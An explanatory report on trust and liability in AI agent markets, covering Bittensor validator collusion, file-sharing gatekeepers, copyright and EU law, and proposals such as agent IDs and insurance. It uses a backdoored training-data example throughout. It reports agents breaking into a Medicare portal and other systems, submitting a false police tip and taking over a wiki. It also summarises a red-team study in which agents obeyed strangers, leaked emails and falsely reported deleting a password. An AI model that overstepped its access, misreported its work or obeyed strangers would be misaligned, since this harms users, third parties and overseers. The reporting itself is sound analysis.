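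For each miner, the network takes the median of the validators' scores, weighted by stake, and cuts any higher score down to it. If three validators with equal stakes give a miner 10%, 15% and 40% of their total scores, the median is 15% and the 40% counts as 15%. This keeps a single validator from inflating an accomplice's score. Validators also earn more the closer their scores are to the median, so the network pays them for agreeing with each other, whether or not they are right.

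Validators' scores were public, so the easiest way for a validator to agree with the others was to copy them. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the organisation behind the network, reports that some validators did no evaluation and earned as much as honest ones, or more. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* attributes this to large copiers submitting the median of the published scores, whereas an honest validator always disagrees with the others a little. According to Taostats' *Weight Copying*, newcomers had a further reason to copy, because some miners ignore validators with little stake and a validator needs good returns to attract stake from investors.

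To deter validators from copying each other's scores, Bittensor mainly has them seal their scores and reveal them later, the same remedy used for sellers who copy each other's answers. Opentensor tested this on past data from 30 subnets by adding a hypothetical copier with 5% of the stake. A long enough delay pushed the copier's return below the median validator's in 20 subnets, but even a delay of almost a day didn't do so in the other ten.

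The copier would probably have carried on in all 30 subnets, because copying earned it more than 82% of the normal return in each. Its alternative is to delegate its stake to an honest validator, who by default keeps 18% of the earnings and leaves it the other 82%. Bittensor's guide also acknowledges that sealing fails if the miners' ranking hardly changes, because old scores are then accurate enough to copy. The same limitation applies to any market where the good sellers stay good.

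Copiers are hard to punish directly because they are hard to identify. If two validators' scores follow each other, the data may not show who copied whom, and an honest validator with a slow connection can look like a copier. Opentensor suggests adding test items with known answers. If one item in 20 is a test, the penalty for failing it has to be about 20 times what a validator gains by skipping an item, much like the deposits for sellers of computing power.

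*Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents a design for language model testing that combines sealed scores with a stake. It expects evaluators to converge on the honest score because that is the obvious one to report, but acknowledges that this alone doesn't make honesty the best strategy. Evaluators could also converge on last month's score or on a score based on the advertised model's reputation.

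### Validators who favour allies

Copied scores can still be roughly right if somebody does the work. Collusion is worse because it makes scores deliberately wrong. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates researchers who review one another's papers and can cheat by giving an ally's paper the top score or marking a rival's down by two levels. Each false score carries a 1% risk of an audit, so a reviewer could submit 68 of them and still have a better than even chance of never being audited.

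On Bittensor, votes count in proportion to stake, so a colluding group needs a large stake rather than many members. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined all 64 subnets active up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority together.

These figures make the concentration look somewhat worse than it is. Most of the wallets belonged to miners, who have less need for a large stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. The wallet counts, up to 20,000 in a single subnet, also seem to include many that had already left. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and their data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. Still, a few large holders clearly could have decided the scores in many subnets,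 though Lui and Sun didn't look for cases where any of them did.

Validators' stakes correlated strongly with their rewards (0.80 to 0.95), while the correlation between miners' trust scores and their rewards was only 0.10 to 0.30. Lui and Sun propose capping how much stake counts per wallet. This would help against large holders who keep all their stake in one wallet, but others could avoid the cap by splitting their stake between several wallets.

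Bittensor's original design, *BitTensor* (2020), assumes that honest participants hold more than half of the stake. Rewards rise more than proportionally with a group's stake, so the honest majority's share grows and a dishonest "cabal" loses share unless it keeps buying stake. By the same logic, a cabal that started with a majority would keep growing, as would a bloc that controls most juries.

Another option is to weight validators by their past record. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) simulated this for a network that anyone can join, where members train an AI model together and vote on whether to accept each new version. Under attack by fake identities, weighting by record gave more correct verdicts than three alternatives, including one that made each newcomer solve a five-second puzzle. But the simulation could compare each verdict with the right answer, which a market that needs validators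 doesn't have. New identities also started with a reputation of 0.5 instead of zero, so an attacker could still gain influence by creating enough of them.

### Moderators and private trackers

Many file sharers also relied on human gatekeepers to judge files. Users of eDonkey, another large network, visited websites such as ShareReactor, where moderators posted links containing the hashes of good files. By following these links, users avoided the network's own search and the decoys it returned.

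Suprnova, the leading BitTorrent index until 2004, had moderators check uploads from people without a record, while proven uploaders could post directly. Pouwelse, Garbacki and colleagues tried to plant fake files there for *The BitTorrent P2P File-Sharing System* (2005), but the moderators filtered them out. The Pirate Bay let anyone post and marked trusted uploaders with a coloured skull. The mark helped people who knew to look for it, but fakes still made up 30% of the site's content when Cuevas and colleagues measured it. Checking before publication seems to have worked much better than cleaning up afterwards, although it took more work and made newcomers wait.

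Private trackers went further and restricted who could download. Most admitted only people invited by a member, and on some, a member whose guest cheated could lose the right to invite others, or even their own account. An expelled user needed another invitation to rejoin, so whitewashing took more effort. Many trackers also required each member to keep a minimum ratio of uploads to downloads.

*Public and Private BitTorrent Communities* (Meulpolder, D'Acunto and colleagues, 2010) compared five communities with more than half a million users. Downloads were far faster in the private ones, which had many more seeders per downloader. The private communities' rules may not fully explain the difference, since people who make the effort to get an invitation are probably already keener to share.

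The ratio rule also hurt honest members. Every upload is somebody else's download, so the ratio for the community as a whole is always 1. Suppose 100 members download 10 gigabytes each, and ten of them have fast servers that supply 600 of the 1,000 gigabytes. The other 90 supply the remaining 400, an average ratio of 0.44. If the minimum is 0.6, most of them fall short however willing they are to share. *Fast Download but Eternal Seeding* (Jia, Rahman and colleagues, 2011) reports that, as a result, members had to leave their computers running for extremely long periods in the hope that somebody would want their files.

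Gatekeepers were also easy to find and prosecute. Swiss police closed ShareReactor in 2004, and Suprnova shut down under legal pressure the same year. In 2007 British and Dutch police closed OiNK, a private music tracker, though a jury later acquitted its founder. A Swedish court convicted four people behind The Pirate Bay in 2009. What.CD, which many of OiNK's members had joined, closed in 2016 after French police seized some of its servers. Its members lost a carefully checked catalogue and the standing they had built over years. A market in lawful data faces less risk from copyright holders, but an attacker can still bribe or hack its gatekeeper, and buyers lose a lot if the gatekeeper fails.

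### Who can refuse a trade

Open agent markets already depend on a few companies that could act as gatekeepers:

| Point of control | What its operator can do | Signs of concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Payment facilitator | Refuse to relay a trader's payments | One facilitator relayed 64% of x402 payments on Base |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the money in a wallet | 99.6% of x402 value moved in Circle's USDC |
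| Catalogue or registry website | Hide a listing | Coinbase runs the main x402 catalogue |
| Skill registry and its scanners | Warn buyers, delete a skill or ban its publisher | ClawHub alone held about 67,000 skills |

These powers differ in how easily a trader can escape them. A seller whom one facilitator turns away can use another or run its own. If a website hides a listing, the listing remains on the blockchain, where other websites can show it. Circle, which issues USDC, is harder to avoid because hardly anyone in this market pays with anything else. In August 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC in the wallets of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, after the US government imposed sanctions on it.

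None of these companies is well placed to judge the engineering firm's complaint. The facilitator and the issuer have power over the payment but never see the photographs. Scanners inspect the goods but can't control the payment, and AIR's fake skill showed that their approval can mean little. An escrow service with a judge, or a full marketplace, would combine the two roles. Either would be better able to help a cheated buyer, but would also have more power to abuse.

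### Bounded or permissionless markets

Tomašev and colleagues argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that, without deliberate design, agents will drift into a vast economy closely tied to the human one. They would prefer that people choose how far to connect the two and build in rules and accountability from the start. A boundary between the two can keep a failure in the agent market from spreading, and it gives somebody the authority to expel cheats. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that agents on an open network with no shared norms or way to resolve disputes don't form a society, however often they deal with each other.

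De Rossi and colleagues take the opposite approach with ERC-8004. Anyone can trade, and buyers add whatever trust services the purchase justifies. A buyer who loses faith in one judge can switch to another. Supporters of open markets can also point to designs that put rules on a public blockchain. *AgentCity* proposes using such rules to separate powers, so that a society of agents doesn't have unchecked control over planning, carrying out and evaluating its own work.

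Experience with file sharing supports boundaries, since moderated sites and private trackers gave users better files and faster downloads than open networks did. But a boundary alone isn't enough. In DeepMind's system, which had only 100 agents, a dishonest bloc still took control of the juries. Bittensor's subnets have limited places and shared rules, but their validators still copied one another. Admission rules also keep out honest sellers who lack an invitation or a deposit, and a closed market can shut down suddenly, as What.CD did.

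The permissionless approach has the weaker record so far, mainly because the optional services have been slow to appear. Xiong and colleagues found no live use of ERC-8004's validation registry by mid-May 2026, and no services that rated the standard's reviewers. Services have appeared in payments, but a few firms dominate, so the freedom to switch is partly theoretical. Buyer and seller also have to agree on a judge before they trade, and a dishonest seller will agree only to a lenient one. These problems may exist because the market is young and most sellers earn too little to pay for much judging.

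The two positions can be combined, because a market can let anyone sell and still restrict who judges. The DeepMind result suggests this approach, since the choice of jurors protected honest agents from a large bloc. An open market could use several competing panels of identified judges, draw jurors from them at random and test them with cases whose answers are known. Somebody would still have to choose the judges, but a buyer who distrusted one panel could insist on another, and the market would stay open even if one panel were closed. The cost would limit this to larger purchases. If five jurors charge $2 each, a dispute over $10 of photographs costs as much as the photographs, while a dispute over a $500 order costs 2% of the price.

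## Who answers for what an agent does

A panel of judges can find against the photograph seller, but the engineering firm gains little if the seller is anonymous or has no money. The problem gets harder when goods pass through several agents before they do harm.

### One poisoned dataset and three agents

Suppose an anonymous person's agent sells bridge photographs with the blue-sticker backdoor, which teaches a detector to miss certain cracks. A data reseller's agent buys the photographs, mixes them with others and sells the collection. The engineering firm's agent buys the collection and trains a crack detector on it. A year later the detector misses a crack with a blue sticker beside it, and the city that owns the bridge has to spend an extra $40,000 on repairs.

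| Party | What it did | Can the city identify it? | Could it have prevented the loss? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph seller | Poisoned the labels | Probably not, beyond a wallet address | Yes | Unlikely, or the money is out of reach |
| Reseller | Passed the photographs on | Perhaps, from the firm's purchase records | Partly, by checking its source | Perhaps |
| Engineering firm | Trained and used the detector | Yes | Partly, by having people inspect the bridge too | Probably, through its insurance |
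| Registry operator | Listed the seller | Yes, if there is an operator | Hardly, because it never saw the photographs | Perhaps |
| Maker of the agent software | Supplied the agents | Usually | Partly, by making agents record their sources | Often |

The poisoner is the most to blame and the hardest to reach. The city will probably sue the engineering firm, because the two have a contract. The firm can then try to recover the money from the reseller, and the reseller from the seller. Whoever can't find anyone further back in the chain bears the loss. This gives firms a reason to buy carefully, even though the poisoner goes unpunished.

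Four separate gaps can keep a victim from getting compensation:

- Detection: nobody notices the harm, or nobody connects it with an agent.
- Attribution: nobody can show which agent caused the harm or on whose instructions.
- Liability: the law doesn't hold the person behind the agent responsible.
- Recovery: that person has no money, or no court can reach it.

A claim must succeed at all four steps. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, independently, 0.7⁴ = 24% of victims get their money. Perfect attribution would raise this to 34%.

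### Whom the record companies sued

The record companies faced a similar choice of whom to sue, and they started with Napster, which copied no songs itself. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), a US appeals court held it responsible for its users' copying on two grounds. Napster knew of specific pirated files and helped people find them. It also profited from the copying while having the power to block users. But the court limited Napster's duty to the file names in its index, which were all its system let it see, and expected the labels to tell it which songs they owned. Napster later said its filter could block 99.4% of the songs the labels had identified, but the trial judge wanted none to get through.

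Later companies avoided a central index. Grokster distributed software for KaZaA's network, and StreamCast made a rival program called Morpheus. Two lower courts ruled in their favour because neither company knew about a particular infringement while it could still stop it. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court reversed on a different ground, holding that a company that distributes a tool to promote infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. The companies had courted former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The court added that a failure to filter would not be enough on its own to make a company liable.

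In March 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court ruled that an internet provider was not liable merely because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright. To be liable, the provider had to intend the infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it. Knowing about infringement might therefore no longer be enough to make a company like Napster liable, but it could still be liable because it profited and had the power to block users.

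From September 2003 until 2008, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) also pursued roughly 35,000 individual users. Its investigators recorded the internet address of someone sharing songs. Its lawyers then sued an unnamed defendant and asked the court to order the internet provider to name the customer. Most people settled for a few thousand dollars.

An internet address identifies a connection, not the person using it. The RIAA dropped one case against a 66-year-old sculptor whose Macintosh could not run the file-sharing program KaZaA. In 2008 Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy, at the University of Washington, showed how weak an address could be as evidence by getting copyright enforcers to send infringement notices for addresses that belonged to printers.

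Cases that went to trial were slow and expensive. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, accused of sharing 24 songs, went through three trials with verdicts between $222,000 and $1.92 million before an appeals court set the damages at the lowest figure in 2012. The RIAA's tax filing for 2008 lists more than $16 million in payments to law firms and about $391,000 recovered, although some of the fees were probably for other cases. The suits may still have deterred people. In a Pew survey, the share of US internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% to 14% within months of the first suits, but people may have become less willing to admit it.

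### What carries over to agent software and registries

A hosted registry such as ClawHub is much like Napster, since its staff can see and delete every listing. The maker of a general-purpose agent is more like the video recorder maker that the Supreme Court protected in 1984 because its product had substantial lawful uses. A company that advertised its agents as a way to post fake reviews would be closer to Grokster.

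These are copyright cases. A victim of poisoned data would have to rely on other law, such as contract, negligence or fraud. US copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for most infringed songs without proof of loss, whereas the city would have to prove its $40,000 loss and trace it to the photographs. US law also generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, but not from copyright claims. A US registry may therefore face less legal risk from a poisoned dataset than from a pirated song.

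Suing individuals would be even harder in an agent market. The labels could get names from internet providers, which had billing records, but there may be no such record for a wallet. Investigators can sometimes trace a wallet's money back to an exchange that checked the owner's identity, but a careful poisoner would avoid leaving that trail.

### Slow reports from known developers

In two incidents in 2026, the developer was a large company with records of its agents' actions, but the victims still waited almost three months to hear about the incidents.

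The first began when OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
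|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 92 |

The government accounts for only nine of the 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, during a review of billions of test and training runs, and another 29 days to send an email. The harm seems to have been small. The prime minister said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

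In the second incident, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October.

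The police could hardly have traced the tip themselves. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields blank. The police learned where the tip came from only because Anthropic searched its own records and reported what it found.

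Complete records don't guarantee detection either. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity.

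A company can also know about an incident and stay silent. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had taken over a German wiki. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'* reports that the company then said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

These companies had unusually many runs to search, so a firm with one agent would find the search easier. But the photograph seller keeps any records on its own machine and has a strong incentive to delete them.

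### Agents that obey strangers and misreport

Even a full record of an agent's actions may not show who is responsible for them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines in February 2026. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, unless a request looked obviously harmful. One researcher told an agent he urgently needed to find a lost message and received a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, the agent sent him nine emails meant for other people. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number included.

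Some of the agents' reports were false. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a researcher's secret password, so it reset its email program and reported that the password was gone. The agent had only cut off its own access, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. An agent outside the laboratory later added the first agent to a list of "arrests" for stealing and deleting the password, although the researcher had shared it and asked for its deletion. A registry that accepts feedback from agents could store accusations like this one.

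The study shows that such failures happen but doesn't show how often. The researchers gave the agents few restrictions and ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting strangers talk directly to an agent. But an agent in an open market has to deal with strangers to do its job.

Suppose a stranger's message persuaded the reseller's agent to buy the poisoned photographs. The payment would carry the reseller's signature, and the agent might report that it had checked the seller. An investigator who relied on the signature or the report would blame the reseller and never look for the stranger. The investigator needs a log of every message the agent received, kept by software the agent cannot control.

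### Contracts made by software

The law is clearest about ordinary purchases. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The act's official commentary treats such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. A reseller therefore can't get out of a sale by saying that no person approved it.

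The answer is less clear if the agent was following a stranger's instructions. The federal E-SIGN Act accepts contracts made by programs only if the programs' actions are legally attributable to the person who would be bound. The reseller could argue that the purchase wasn't its act, but its case would probably be weak, since it gave the agent a wallet and left it to deal with strangers. The uniform act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a program, but not mistakes the program makes.

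Courts have shown little sympathy for companies that blame their software. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal disagreed and awarded about C$650 in damages to a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

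### European product and AI law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof that they were careless. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect too hard to prove, a court can presume it, provided the claimant shows it is likely. A manufacturer owes no less when an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

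The city couldn't claim under the directive, because only individuals can, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't purely for business use, or loss of non-business data. If the bridge failed and injured a driver, the driver could probably claim against the engineering firm as the maker of the detector. A claim against the photograph seller would be harder. Under the directive's preamble, information, such as the content of digital files, isn't a product, so a dataset sold on its own may not count. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which may protect hobbyists who publish agent tools. A company that builds such a tool into its own product is still liable for the result.

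When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or, failing that, certain other businesses in the supply chain. This works well for household goods such as toasters, but when an agent downloads a skill from an anonymous foreign author, there may be no such business to claim against.

The EU AI Act covers prevention and reporting, not compensation. Since August 2025, it has required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a false tip in a spam folder would be unlikely to qualify, even in Europe.

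Stricter duties cover "high-risk" systems, which could include a crack detector if a regulator considered it a safety component for managing road traffic. The supplier would normally have 15 days to report a serious incident after linking it to the system, and the system's users would have to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for this category from August 2026 to December 2027. Once they apply, the six-month minimum would still be too short for the example above, in which the fault takes a year to appear.

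In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, so the city would have to rely on national law.

### An organisation with no one in charge

Some online markets have no company behind them. In 2021, the founders of bZx, a trading system on Ethereum, handed control to the Ooki DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation whose members voted with tokens. The founders told the bZx community that this would help protect the system from regulators.

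The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, sued the DAO in 2022 for offering illegal trades. The DAO had no office to deliver the papers to, so the regulator posted them in the help chat on the DAO's website and in its online forum. A federal court in California accepted this and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that people can sue even though it has never registered. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542, stop trading and take down its website.

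The case shows that a group can't avoid a lawsuit just by having no legal form. It is weaker evidence about who has to pay, because the court heard no opposing arguments. The regulator had separately settled with the founders and their company for $250,000, which it could do because it knew their names.

In a private lawsuit, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, users who had lost about $1.7 million when a hacker robbed the system sued the DAO's token holders. In 2023 another California federal court let the case proceed on the theory that the token holders were partners, which can make each of them liable for the whole loss. People who vote on how to run an agent registry could face a similar claim. If nobody can change the registry contract, there are no voters to sue, so a victim has even less recourse.

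### Four proposals

Each of the main proposals narrows a different gap:

| Proposal | Gap it narrows | Effect on privacy | Cost | Agents run from other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID tied to a responsible party | Attribution | Somebody holds the owner's name | Identity checks and renewals | Useful only if foreign authorities cooperate |
| Signed delegation record | Attribution and liability | Shows what people ask agents to do | Low for each purchase | Works anywhere, if both sides use the same format |
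| Compulsory insurance or deposit | Recovery | Insurers want to see the agent's activity | Premiums or locked-up money | A deposit works without a foreign court |
| Duties on intermediaries | Detection, attribution and recovery | Intermediaries collect data on traders | Staff, and mistakes that hurt honest sellers | Reaches foreign sellers only through local intermediaries |

**Agent IDs** could work like car number plates, which everyone can see but only an authority can trace to the owner, and only for a good reason. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running copy of an AI system. The identifier could also carry information such as the system's safety record. Designs like *Binding Agent ID* would hide the owner's name from trading partners.

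In the chain of three agents, an ID would lead the reseller to the photograph seller's registered owner. That owner might have rented out their name for $20 or had their key stolen. An ID also doesn't show who instructed the agent. If every purchase required one, the authority could build a detailed record of people's reading and business. A market could instead require IDs only for larger sales, or for agents that can do serious damage. Most x402 payments are for less than ten cents and hardly justify an identity check.

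**Signed delegation records** show what a principal allowed an agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The principal issues a signed credential that identifies the principal and the agent and states the limits on what the agent may do. A service can check the credential before acting, and a court can later use it to check whether the agent went beyond its instructions.

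Such a record might have stopped the agent in Shapira and colleagues' study from releasing the emails, if the mail server had required the owner's authorisation for each export. But a record protects the owner only as far as a system enforces it, and a study by You and colleagues found that a signed mandate often contains conditions that the wallet's signature doesn't. Each agent in a chain could also attach the hash of the previous agent's record, so that the city could trace the photographs back to their source. If the reseller wants to keep its suppliers secret, it could publish only the hash and show the full record in a dispute. For the photograph seller, the trail would still end at a key unless an ID connects that key to a person.

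**Compulsory insurance** addresses the problem that people who can't pay for the harm they cause have less reason to prevent it. Suppose the reseller could avoid a 1% risk of the $40,000 loss by spending $50 on checks. The checks are worthwhile, because the risk costs $400 on average. But a reseller with only $1,000 can't lose more than that, so its own average loss is $10 and it skips the checks. An insurer that had to pay the full $40,000 could require them.

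Insurance could cost more than the collection being sold. If one collection in 1,000 caused such a loss, the insurer would need $40 per sale just to cover claims, even on a $10 collection. Nobody yet has the claims history to say whether the real rate is one in 1,000 or one in a million. Some insurers are offering less cover for AI, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies.

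A deposit avoids the need for an insurer or a foreign court, but it has to be as large as the possible loss and stay locked until hidden faults have had time to appear. At 5% interest, a $40,000 deposit costs $2,000 a year, far more than a typical seller on Base earns. It makes more sense to require insurance from the engineering firm that uses the detector, just as motor insurance is required of drivers rather than of the companies that make the bolts. The firm is easy to find, knows how much damage a missed crack could do, and is subject to local courts wherever its data came from. Buying from strangers would raise its premiums, which would give it a reason to demand IDs and records from its suppliers.

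**Duties on intermediaries** use existing points of control, such as catalogues, skill registries and payment services. The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online marketplaces to collect a trader's name, address, identity document and payment details before the trader can sell to consumers. It exempts small marketplaces, and it wouldn't cover the photographs, because the engineering firm isn't a consumer. Extending it to sales between businesses would help with attribution but end anonymous selling on any marketplace that complied.

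A lighter duty would be to remove a listing, or hold back a payment, after a credible complaint. Rivals could abuse this with false complaints, so sellers would need a way to reply. Registries could also be required to warn earlier buyers when they delete a bad item. This takes little effort and directly addresses the problem of detection. In the example, the engineering firm might have heard about the photographs months before the detector missed the crack.

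Foreign operators can delay enforcement for years, as KaZaA's owners did. Its original owner, a Dutch company, sold it in 2002 to Sharman Networks, which was registered in Vanuatu and ran the business from Australia. Record labels won in an Australian court in 2005, and Sharman settled for more than $100 million in 2006, nearly five years after the first US lawsuit over KaZaA's network. The labels could collect because Sharman had managers in Sydney and income from advertising, neither of which an anonymous seller of poisoned photographs has.
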